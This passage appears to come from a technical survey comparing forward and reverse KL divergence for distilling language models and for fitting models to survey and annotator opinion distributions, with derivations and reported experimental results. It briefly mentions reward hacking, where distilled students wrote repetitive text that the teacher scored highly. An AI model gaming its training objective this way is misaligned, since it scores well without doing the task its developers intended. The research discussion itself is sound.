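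At ordinary levels of uncertainty, the target is sharper than the teacher's distribution. Suppose a teacher with GPT-2's vocabulary gives 1931 a probability of 52%, 1933 46%, and a third year 2%. The exponent is about 13, so the ideal student gives 1931 about 83% and 1933 about 17%, turning a nearly even split into a clear preference. The students in the experiments were too small to reach their targets, and for two of the three pairs their entropy was closer to the teacher's than with plain reverse KL.

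Changing the target can also change whether forward or reverse KL scores better. Distillation often softens the teacher's distribution by dividing its logits by a temperature before the softmax. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL did better on instruction-following benchmarks at a temperature of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged, but forward KL did better at higher temperatures.

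## One small mathematics student taught four ways

Before 2023, engineers mostly distilled language models with forward KL, often by fine-tuning the student on text the teacher had generated. Reverse KL became a common alternative after two papers at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong, Wei and Huang argued that a small student can't cover everything a large teacher might write, so it should concentrate on what the teacher is most likely to write. They minimised reverse KL over whole texts sampled from the student during training. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal and colleagues focused more on training the student on its own text. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation, lets users set the share of training text that the student writes and choose forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture as the divergence.

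In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a simple recipe that combined student prefixes with reverse KL. The student writes a reply, and each token earns a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning program can do the training. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the recipe credits each token only with its own reward and ignores its effect on later tokens.

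Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose reverse KL in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* because it keeps the student from spreading over many poor options and leaves fewer opportunities for "reward hacking". Reward hacking means scoring well on the training objective without doing the task well. Yet Gu and colleagues had already seen it under reverse KL, when students wrote repetitive text to which the teacher assigned high probability. Zhang and colleagues also count about 5.4 distinct solutions per problem in the 2024 AIME, so a mode-seeking student probably misses some valid methods.

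### MiniLLM's calibration claim

Gu and colleagues reported that reverse KL gave better calibration, a surprising result for a method that is supposed to make students overconfident. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) without giving the models worked examples, on two classification tasks. In SST-2, models judge whether a film review is positive, and in BoolQ, they answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The study compared MiniLLM, the reverse-KL student, with a student trained with forward KL to match the teacher's next-token distributions on fixed texts, and with another fine-tuned on the teacher's own texts. MiniLLM had a lower ECE than both, but a higher one than the teacher.

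This is consistent with mode-seeking, because a student can lose most of its teacher's variety in long replies and still give sensible probabilities to "yes" and "no". The MiniLLM student was also more accurate than the baselines, which can lower ECE without a change in confidence. If a model is 90% confident and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

MiniLLM also differed from the baselines in more than the direction of the KL. It trained the student on text the student had generated, mixed in some sampling from the teacher and added a loss on ordinary text. Any of these differences could explain its advantage.

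### Why each direction comes with its own prefixes

The usual pairing of reverse KL with student prefixes follows from the chain rule for probabilities, which makes the log-ratio between teacher and student a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Forward KL averages this sum over texts that the teacher writes. The term for position $t$ depends only on the prefix and the next token, and the teacher supplies both. Averaging over the next token first gives a forward KL at each prefix:

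$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Reverse KL averages over the student's texts, so the student supplies both the prefix and the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The source of the prefixes can matter for hedging. Suppose a reply about the bridge starts with "Probably" or "In" and then gives 1931 or 1933. The teacher uses each opening half the time, but the student starts with "Probably" in only one reply out of ten. After "In", both models give the same probability to each year. After "Probably", the teacher gives each year half the time, while the student gives 1931 nine times out of ten.

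Forward KL between the whole replies is 0.77 nats, and a third of it comes from the disagreement after "Probably". Reverse KL is 0.40 nats, and only 9% of it comes from that disagreement, because the student rarely starts a reply with "Probably". When a student that seldom hedges trains on its own text, it therefore gets little training on what should follow a hedge.

When we compare next-token distributions directly, we can use either forward or reverse KL, on prefixes written by either the teacher or the student. This gives four objectives, two of which don't correspond to a KL between whole texts.

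Even the usual on-policy method doesn't quite minimise whole-text reverse KL. The full gradient includes a term for each token's effect on how far the student and teacher diverge later in the text. MiniLLM keeps this term, but most training code drops it. In the example, the term would push the student away from "Probably", because the two models diverge after that word. Whole-text reverse KL can therefore teach a student to avoid a hedge just because the student handles the rest of the sentence badly.

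### The gradient at a single prefix

At a fixed prefix, write $p$ and $q$ for the two next-token distributions. Only $q$ depends on the student's parameters $\theta$, so the gradient of forward KL is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta\log q(y)\right].$$

A training step therefore raises the student's log-probability for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token. This is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's whole distribution instead of a single sampled token.

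For reverse KL, the average itself depends on $\theta$. Differentiating $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ gives two terms, one of which is $\sum_y\nabla_\theta q(y)$. That term is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Using $\nabla_\theta q=q\,\nabla_\theta\log q$ on the other gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\big(\log q(y)-\log p(y)\big)\nabla_\theta\log q(y)\right].$$

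This is the gradient a basic reinforcement-learning method would follow if the student drew a token $y$ and received the reward $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$. Thinking Machines Lab's recipe uses this reward.

Student A from the first section, with probabilities (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), shows how the two gradients treat an answer the student rarely gives. Under reverse KL, A gets a large reward of 2.8 when it draws 1933, but that happens only 3% of the time. On average, forward KL pushes up the logit for 1933 about 4.6 times as hard as reverse KL does. If A's probability for 1933 fell to 0.1%, the ratio would be about 70. Reverse KL still raises the probability of a minority answer that the student has nearly stopped giving, but very slowly.

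### Four students and their scores

The two crossed objectives were largely untested until *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared all four. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The main text lists the standard models as teachers, but an appendix lists the base versions, whose outputs would probably be more varied. Each student trained for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, with exact KLs over the full vocabulary. Training covered either only the first 128 tokens of each solution or up to 4,096.

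The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, and two harder competition sets, AMC23 and AIME 2024. The students had three attempts at each GSM8K and MATH500 problem and five at each competition problem, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. The table gives the MATH500 results with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Its last column gives the average accuracy after the later round of reinforcement learning described below.

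| Tokens in training | Prefixes | KL | Avg@3 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Average length | Avg@3 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Student | Forward | 34.3 | 55.6 | 3,876 | 42.8 |
| 128 | Student | Reverse | 42.7 | 55.3 | 2,482 | 43.5 |
| 128 | Teacher | Forward | 37.7 | 54.1 | 2,727 | 42.8 |
| 128 | Teacher | Reverse | 41.3 | 54.7 | 2,140 | 41.7 |
| 4,096 | Student | Forward | 46.4 | 60.7 | 2,031 | 47.6 |
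| 4,096 | Student | Reverse | 47.4 | 60.0 | 8,189 | 39.9 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | Forward | 42.1 | 57.1 | 6,257 | 40.6 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | Reverse | 43.5 | 56.1 | 7,951 | 35.1 |

Reverse KL gave an average accuracy 2.45 points higher than forward KL across all benchmarks, teachers and prefix sources. The lead was 3.68 points with 128 tokens and 1.21 with 4,096. But in Pass@k, the two directions were within 0.3 points of each other on average with 128 tokens, and reverse KL was 1.4 points behind with 4,096. At 4,096 tokens, reverse KL had lower Pass@k in 12 of the 16 comparisons and higher Pass@k in only one.

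The pattern is clearest in the first two rows of the table, where allowing three attempts instead of one adds 21 points to the forward-KL student's score but only 13 to the reverse-KL student's. The forward-KL student can solve about as many problems as the reverse-KL student, but less reliably.

Part of the 128-token gap may come from forward KL harming the student rather than reverse KL improving it. Zucchet and Linderman tested the untrained student with the same sampling settings, and it scored 42.9% on MATH500. None of the 128-token students in the table scored higher, though the prompts may have differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

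Student prefixes also improved accuracy, raising Avg@k by 1.80 points and Pass@k by 2.11 on average, mostly in the longer setting. But with 128 tokens, a training step on student prefixes took about 3.6 times as much computation as one on stored teacher texts with stored probabilities.

### Replies that don't stop

With 4,096 training tokens, reverse KL drove the student's average entropy close to zero and produced very long replies. On GSM8K, the reverse-KL student trained on its own prefixes with the smaller teacher averaged 8,166 tokens per reply, almost exactly the limit, while the matching forward-KL student averaged 582. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 69.8% and 68.9%, so the reverse-KL student must usually have reached an answer and then kept writing.

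This makes the entropy figure hard to interpret, because the average is over all tokens and long replies count for more. Suppose a solution has 600 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats, and the model follows it with 7,500 tokens of predictable repetition. The average drops to about 0.02 nats, even though the model is just as uncertain while solving the problem. Zucchet and Linderman, who used the same kind of average, warn that it can move in the opposite direction from an average taken reply by reply.

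The Pass@k results suggest that reverse KL removed some real variety, but the loss was modest, much smaller than "entropy close to zero" makes it sound. Forward KL also produced long replies, averaging 6,134 tokens on MATH500 with student prefixes and the 8-billion-parameter teacher.

### What reinforcement learning did to the ranking

Zhao and colleagues then trained every student further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem (here, eight), and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. They rewarded only correct final answers and used no KL penalty to keep the students close to their starting point.

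The ranking reversed for the students trained on 4,096 tokens of their own text with the smaller teacher. In the training curves, the reverse-KL student's MATH500 score fell from about 45% to about 36%, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to about 45%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO trains a student by comparing its answers to the same problem, so a low-entropy student learns nothing from a problem if its eight answers are all right or all wrong. This would explain why a student stops improving, but not why its accuracy falls by nine points. The runaway replies may have contributed to the fall, since replies were limited to 4,096 tokens during reinforcement learning.

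The other students weaken the case but don't overturn it. Across the eight matched pairs, the forward-KL student finished ahead on MATH500 in five, tied in one and behind in two. Six of the eight reverse-KL students were less accurate after reinforcement learning than before, compared with two of the eight forward-KL students. One of those two forward-KL students fell from 45.7% to 37.3%, about as badly as the reverse-KL students did.

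### Mixing the two, or training on less text

The same paper tests a weighted sum of the two divergences at each prefix,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

for the smaller teacher, student prefixes and 4,096 tokens. An even mixture still produced overlong replies. A mixture with mostly forward KL kept nearly all of reverse KL's accuracy, and sometimes slightly exceeded it, while holding entropy and length steady. A fairly small amount of reverse KL seems to be enough for the gain in accuracy.

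A second remedy was to keep pure reverse KL but train first on short stretches of the student's replies, moving to longer ones only while entropy on separate problems stayed above a threshold. With the smaller teacher, MATH500 accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.4%, Pass@3 rose from 60.0% to 73.7%, and the average reply shrank from 8,189 tokens to 1,049.

That Pass@3 is 13 points above forward KL's best in the main experiment. But Pass@5 on AMC23 fell from 52.5% to 45.0% with the larger teacher. Still, on MATH500, the length of the training text mattered far more than the direction of the KL, even for the measure on which forward KL is supposed to do better.

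### A second experiment with the opposite ranking

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, also tested both KL directions with both prefix sources, and found forward KL safer. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on three tasks. In Countdown, the student combines three numbers to reach a target. Science and MedReason have multiple-choice questions on science and medicine. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL and 35–72% with reverse KL, across both prefix sources and two learning rates.

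The full set of results for MedReason shows where reverse KL failed.

| KL | Prefixes | Accuracy at the lower learning rate (%) | Accuracy at the higher learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Student | 67.0 | 55.7 |
| Forward | Teacher | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| Reverse | Student | 69.3 | 59.3 |
| Reverse | Teacher | 5.7 | 46.0 |

With student prefixes, reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL at both learning rates. The large losses came with teacher prefixes. The 5.7% result also varied widely between runs, and it rose to 27.0% when the teacher sampled its texts at a higher temperature.

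Piskorz and colleagues explain this sensitivity with the logit gradients given in the previous section. Forward KL's push on a logit always lies between −1 and 1. They prove that a small change in the source of the prefixes can therefore change the average update only slightly, as long as the network's logits don't respond too steeply to its parameters. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. If the student is evenly split between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them probability $\delta$, the push on each logit has size

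$$\tfrac14\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

When $\delta$ is one in a million, this is about 3.5, while forward KL's push is 0.5. A few such prefixes can dominate an update.

The practical evidence is consistent with the theorem. In the Countdown runs, training scaled down every recorded gradient to a fixed maximum size. Without that limit, reverse KL's accuracy fell substantially, while forward KL still worked at the larger learning rates. However, the theorem covers only a single update, so it doesn't show that the finished students must be similar.

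### Why the two experiments disagree on accuracy

Learning rates are the most obvious difference. Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 and 100 times as high as those of Zhao and colleagues, though for 150 steps instead of 1,000. High rates make reverse KL's occasional extreme gradients more harmful, while low rates avoid this but may leave forward KL training unfinished. Consistent with this, in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, forward KL gained 3.80 points of average accuracy when training moved from 128 to 4,096 tokens, while reverse KL gained only 1.32.

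The teachers also differed. Piskorz and colleagues trained a separate teacher for each task, then sharpened its distribution with a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Sharpening the bridge teacher leaves 1931 and 1933 equally likely but cuts 1932 from 2% to 0.08%. For the evenly spread student B, this raises the reverse KL penalty for 1932 from 0.94 to 2.0 nats. Sharpening therefore makes extreme gradients more likely.

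Sharpening also makes minority behaviours rarer in the teacher that the student imitates. A 60–40 split becomes 69–31. If the original teacher gives one of two possible answers 10% of the time, the sharpened teacher gives it about 1% of the time, and so would even a perfect forward-KL student.

Finally, the tasks differed in length. The Llama teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, too short for the runaway replies that Zhao and colleagues saw. Piskorz and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5 models and teacher answers averaging 622 tokens. On MATH500, reverse KL with student prefixes did best, reaching 59.0%, up from 53.1% before training. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' ranking on the most similar task, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once and reported the best score from any point in the run.

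The sampling temperature at test time can also create a gap. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs, which used Zhao and colleagues' learning rate, forward KL lowered MATH500 accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1. At 0.6, all twelve of their students beat the untrained model, scoring between 43.0% and 46.3%. A student with more entropy is more likely to draw a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, and a lower temperature prevents some of those errors. Zhao and colleagues also tested at 0.6, so temperature can't explain their whole gap.

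### Agreement on coverage

The two experiments agree much better on how many problems a student can solve in several attempts. On Countdown, with student prefixes and the lower learning rate, forward and reverse KL had similar accuracy on one attempt, but forward KL clearly did better with ten. Qwen2.5 students showed the same pattern. This is stronger evidence than Zhao and colleagues' Pass@3, because ten attempts reveal more of the distribution and the students were about equally accurate on one attempt.

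Forward KL didn't have the same advantage on a harder, four-number version of Countdown. The prefix source mattered more there, and training on student prefixes raised both single-attempt and ten-attempt accuracy by 10–15% with either forward or reverse KL.

Piskorz and colleagues also continued training the students with reinforcement learning, on a four-number version of the task. Students trained with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed, much as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The students that finished best had started near zero, and had trained on teacher prefixes with either forward KL at the lower rate or reverse KL at the higher rate. Reverse KL therefore doesn't always ruin a student for reinforcement learning. These scores come from the training problems, so they may overstate how well the students would do on new ones.

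### Which choice lowers entropy

Zucchet and Linderman tested whether reverse KL or the student's own text lowers entropy in on-policy distillation. They used Qwen3 teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and the same 0.6-billion-parameter base student. For each teacher, they trained the student with forward and reverse KL on each of two prefix sources, for twelve runs in total.

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both prefix sources. Student prefixes gave somewhat higher entropy than teacher prefixes, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. So the low entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, and using the student's own text slightly offsets it. The teacher's size hardly mattered, probably because all three teachers had learned from the same larger models and had almost the same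 entropy.

A student's own texts change as it trains, which can shift its entropy even if its behaviour at a given prefix stays the same. Zucchet and Linderman therefore also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher solutions, and forward and reverse KL again moved it in opposite directions. Each condition had only one run, but the result held across all three teachers.

These runs don't test the entropy identity from the previous section, because their weights were stored at such low precision that rounding erased tiny updates to the parameters that scale the final logits.

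### Entropy that isn't doubt

Higher entropy doesn't always mean that a student has learned its teacher's uncertainty. When Piskorz and colleagues trained Llama students with forward KL on their own text, the replies became largely incoherent early in training. Given these incoherent prefixes, both teacher and student produced nearly uniform distributions, and the teacher's entropy approached the maximum that the vocabulary allows. The KL between them was therefore small, even though the student was generating nonsense.

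Training then repaired the replies from the beginning onwards, because better early tokens gave the teacher more sensible text to continue. After 50 steps, the student still answered science questions well at temperatures up to 0.7, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 1, where its entropy exceeded 7 nats. That entropy is a poor measure of how uncertain the student is about its answers.

With the opposite combination, reverse KL on student prefixes, a student can fail to learn something the teacher does consistently. Piskorz and colleagues told a Qwen2.5 teacher to reason only in Spanish and distilled it into a smaller student on science questions. Three of the four combinations produced students that wrote almost entirely in Spanish, but the student trained with reverse KL on its own prefixes mostly kept writing in English.

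Their explanation is that the teacher, given an English prefix, still assigns a high probability to continuing in English. Training with reverse KL can then settle on English, and the student almost never writes the Spanish words that would earn a large reward. Hedging could fail to transfer in the same way. If a student opens with a flat assertion, a cautious teacher may assign the highest probability to a confident continuation, so training would do little to teach the student the teacher's caution. However, the experiment had only one run per condition, and language is easier to detect than doubt.

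## Supervisors who disagree: opinion surveys and split labels

Each student in the last section learned from a single model. A group of people who disagree has no single distribution for a student to copy, so training has to combine its members' distributions. Forward and reverse KL combine them differently, so the choice between them can matter even for a student that can represent any distribution exactly.

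### Two ways to average a group

Suppose supervisor $k$ has a distribution $p_k$ over answers and a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to one. At each training step, the engineer picks supervisor $k$ with probability $w_k$ and updates the student to lower the KL divergence between that supervisor's distribution and the student's. The expected loss is the weighted average of the supervisors' divergences.

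For forward KL, let $\bar p=\sum_k w_k p_k$ be the weighted arithmetic mean of the supervisors' distributions. We can split each log-ratio into $\log\frac{p_k}{q}=\log\frac{p_k}{\bar p}+\log\frac{\bar p}{q}$. Averaging over supervisors then gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)+\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the student, and it reaches zero when $q=\bar p$, so the best student is the arithmetic mean.

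For reverse KL, the student's own distribution multiplies every logarithm, so the supervisors' log-probabilities are what we average:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k)=\sum_y q(y)\Big[\log q(y)-\sum_k w_k\log p_k(y)\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)-\log c,$$

$$g(y)=\frac1c\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k},\qquad c=\sum_y\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best student is now $g$, the normalised geometric mean.

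Statisticians call the arithmetic mean the linear opinion pool and the geometric mean the logarithmic, or log-linear, opinion pool. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) credits the first to Stone (1961) and the second to Genest (1984). *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) ties each pool to one direction of the KL divergence. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same two pools with "forward" and "reverse" swapped, so the labels need checking when reading the proofs.

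### A group split 80 to 20

Suppose 80% of the supervisors give answer A a probability of 0.99, the other 20% give it 0.01, and all of them give the remaining probability to answer B. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities for B is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99, or 20.6%.

With two answers, the geometric mean is easiest to find from the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, because the logarithmic pool averages them. The majority's log odds are log 99, or 4.6, and the minority's are −4.6, so the weighted average is 2.76. This corresponds to odds of about 16 to 1 for A and leaves B with 6.0%. The table shows how B's share changes with the group.

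| Supervisors | B under forward KL | B under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% give A 0.99, 20% give A 0.01 | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| 80% give A 0.9999, 20% give A 0.0001 | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| 80% give A 0.99, 20% give A 0.0001 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| 50% give A 0.99, 50% give A 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone gives A 0.794 | 20.6% | 20.6% |

Under forward KL, the minority keeps roughly its share of the group, regardless of how certain either camp is. Under reverse KL, its share also depends on certainty. The minority almost disappears if both camps become more certain, but its share more than doubles if only the minority does. These differences would not show up in an experiment on evenly divided questions, where both directions give 50%.

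Reverse KL produces the geometric mean only when it compares the student with each supervisor separately. If the engineer first averages the supervisors into one distribution and trains the student on that, a student that can match the average keeps the 20.6% under either forward or reverse KL.

With three answers, reverse KL can even favour one that no supervisor ranks first. Suppose half the supervisors give the probabilities (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) to raising a tax, leaving it alone and cutting it, and the other half give (0.01, 0.20, 0.79). Forward KL gives the arithmetic mean, (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), which preserves the split. Reverse KL gives the normalised geometric mean, about (0.24, 0.53, 0.24), so the student mostly recommends leaving the tax alone. "Mode-seeking" is a misleading description of reverse KL here, since the student puts most of its probability on the compromise between the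 two peaks.

### When one supervisor should have a veto

Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, likens the reverse KL optimum to a logical AND and the forward KL optimum to an OR. Reverse KL yields the geometric mean, where an answer does well only if every supervisor gives it some probability. Forward KL yields the arithmetic mean, where one supervisor who strongly favors an answer is enough to keep it.

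A near-zero probability therefore works almost as a veto under reverse KL. Suppose two doctors with equal weight consider a drug. One gives prescribing it a probability of 50%, while the other knows the patient is allergic and gives it one in a million. The student prescribes the drug 25% of the time under forward KL and 0.1% under reverse KL. The veto weakens in a larger group. If nine doctors give 50% and one gives one in a million, the figures become 45% and 20%. But under reverse KL, an exact zero from one doctor rules the answer out whatever the size of the group.

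A veto makes sense when a low probability reflects knowledge that the other supervisors lack, or when a bad action would do much more harm than a missed opportunity. Some people in forecasting also favor the logarithmic pool, partly because it can be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains. A veto makes little sense in an opinion survey, because someone who would never choose an answer has no special knowledge of how often other people choose it. Under reverse KL, anyone could also suppress an answer by overstating their certainty.

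The mathematics doesn't determine which pool to use. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) suggests that philosophers can argue from a preferred divergence to a pool, or from a preferred pool to a divergence. For imitation, starting from the pool seems easier, since we can ask directly whether an answer given by a fifth of the supervisors should make up a fifth of the student's answers.

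### Majority-vote labels

For each example, many data sets record only the label that most annotators chose. If 80 out of 100 annotators choose A and the other 20 choose B, the label is A, just as it would be if 51 or 99 had chosen A. Recording only A discards the minority's answers before training begins. The target puts all its probability on A, so the best student gives B zero probability under either direction of KL.

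Researchers call a single label "hard" and the full distribution of votes "soft". If 80% of annotators choose A and 20% choose B, training on every vote as a separate hard label gives an average loss of $-0.8\log q(A)-0.2\log q(B)$. This is the same loss as with a soft label, and the best student gives B a probability of 20%. Training on only the majority label loses the disagreement because it discards every vote for B.

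Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared majority-vote labels with soft labels on three data sets. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per example on whether one sentence follows from another, POPQUORN has about seven politeness ratings per text, and a hard subset of CIFAR-10H has about 50 judgments per image on what it shows. They trained small classifiers on fixed embeddings, with ten random seeds per condition.

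| Data set | KL to annotators, majority label | KL to annotators, soft label | Accuracy, majority label (%) | Accuracy, soft label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Soft labels brought the student closer to the annotators every time, without clearly reducing accuracy. The paper reports an average KL reduction of 32%, but only the image data show a reduction that large, and the average over the three rows is about 20%. Soft labels also helped the student to be unsure about the examples on which annotators disagreed. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the student's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

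Singh and colleagues also argue that reverse KL would bring back the majority vote. They claim that when annotators split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest for a student that puts all its probability on the first answer. This is wrong, because that student has a reverse KL of 0.51 nats, while a student that copies the split has zero. Reverse KL loses minority answers when the student can't match the target or is compared with each annotator separately, but neither condition applies here.

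Evaluation can hide the loss of disagreement. According to *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), most papers that proposed new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against hard labels. If a test draws one answer per question and compares it with the majority label, a student that always answers A on our 80–20 question scores 100%, while one that copies the split scores about 80%.

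### Fitting students to opinion surveys

Opinion surveys provide unusually good targets because they show how a whole population divides over the same question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a data set of 3,362 survey questions with answers from 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Democrats or people on low incomes. Each prompt names a group and asks a multiple-choice question. Training minimises the forward KL from the distribution of the group's real answers to the student's probabilities for the option letters. Suh and colleagues chose this direction because it is mode-covering.

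They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answer options, to turn the prediction into the real distribution. They tested the students on unseen questions from the Pew Research Center, whose surveys supplied the training data, and from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

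| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Fine-tuned on each group's most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 single answers in the right proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned on the full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| A second sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

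Training on the most common answer was hardly better than giving every option the same probability. Training on single answers in the right proportions did almost as well as training on the full distribution, as we would expect if the majority vote causes the harm. Even the best student closed only about half the gap between the untrained model and a fresh sample of people, although larger models did somewhat better. The chat version of the same model, which its developers had also trained on human feedback, initially scored 0.308 on the Pew questions, far worse than equal probabilities, because it put most of its probability on one letter. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.109.

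Part of the improvement comes from making the model less confident. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a similar loss and cut the average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting only a single temperature for all questions cut it to 0.17, which is more than half of that gain.

Ordinary fine-tuning on individual people's answers can also restore the spread of a group's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on answers from three large surveys. They measured how often two answers drawn from the model agree, divided by how often two people in the same demographic group agree. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied much less than people's.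 After training on more than about 3,000 answers, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. One model that began near it rose to 2.2 on the General Social Survey before recovering.

This ratio measures only the amount of spread. A student that reversed the majority and minority, giving B 79.4% and A 20.6%, would have the same ratio as the student that copied our 80–20 group correctly.

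### Whose opinions the student learns

A student can also predict a population's answers well while largely ignoring who is answering. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used forward KL to train seven models on the World Values Survey. The models learned to predict how people in a named country would answer, and were tested on new countries, new questions or both. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training raised the average similarity to the real answers from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model still scored 0.79 when the country in the prompt was replaced with a random one, so most of the gain came from learning how people in general answer such questions. All seven models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's real answers do.

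Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, found the same problem among groups of Americans. They trained Qwen3-4B with forward KL on 174 Pew questions and measured its distance from the real answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The distance fell from 0.169 to 0.0075, but a baseline that gave everyone the national average did slightly better, at 0.0071. They also measured how well the direction in which the student's answers for each group departed from the average matched that of the group's real answers. This correlation fell from 0.22 before training to 0.08 after.

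A low average distance can hide this. A student that doesn't distinguish between groups minimises forward KL by giving every group the arithmetic mean of their distributions. Suppose 90% of a small group favours B, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the group makes up 5% of the population. The mean gives B 14%, which is close to right for nearly everyone but badly wrong when the prompt names the small group.

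Suh and colleagues had better results. Their fine-tuned student's predictions shifted with the education level in the prompt roughly as real opinions do, even for levels it hadn't seen in training. They trained on about 18 times as many questions as Ma and colleagues, and each prompt named one trait instead of up to twelve. Either difference might explain the better results.

Ma and colleagues also trained a student with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for matching each respondent's answer. It followed group differences better, with a correlation of 0.30, but its distance from the real answers was 0.10, because this reward favours the most common answer. Adding a reward for matching each group's distribution reduced the distance to 0.07 and raised the correlation slightly. Of the three students, the one that best matched the overall spread of answers was the worst at following group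 differences.

### Reverse KL on the same data

None of these survey experiments compares forward with reverse KL. Suh and colleagues tried one other loss, the Wasserstein distance itself, and it gave similar distances. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, print a reverse-KL loss and use it on several surveys, including the data set from Cao and colleagues. The formula may be a mistake, because they describe their first training stage as the approach Suh and Cao used, and both of those papers print forward KL. Their student models beat ones trained the earlier way, but their method also adds a second training stage that compares groups with each other, so we can't credit the improvement to reverse KL.

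Researchers have tried reverse KL on annotators' labels, usually calling it "inverse KL". Two later papers credit this loss to *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari et al., 2021). *Solving Label Variation in Scientific Information Extraction via Multi-Task Learning* (2023) compared it with the standard version and found little difference. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen et al., 2026) tried both on hate-speech data, and only the standard version appears among its best configurations.

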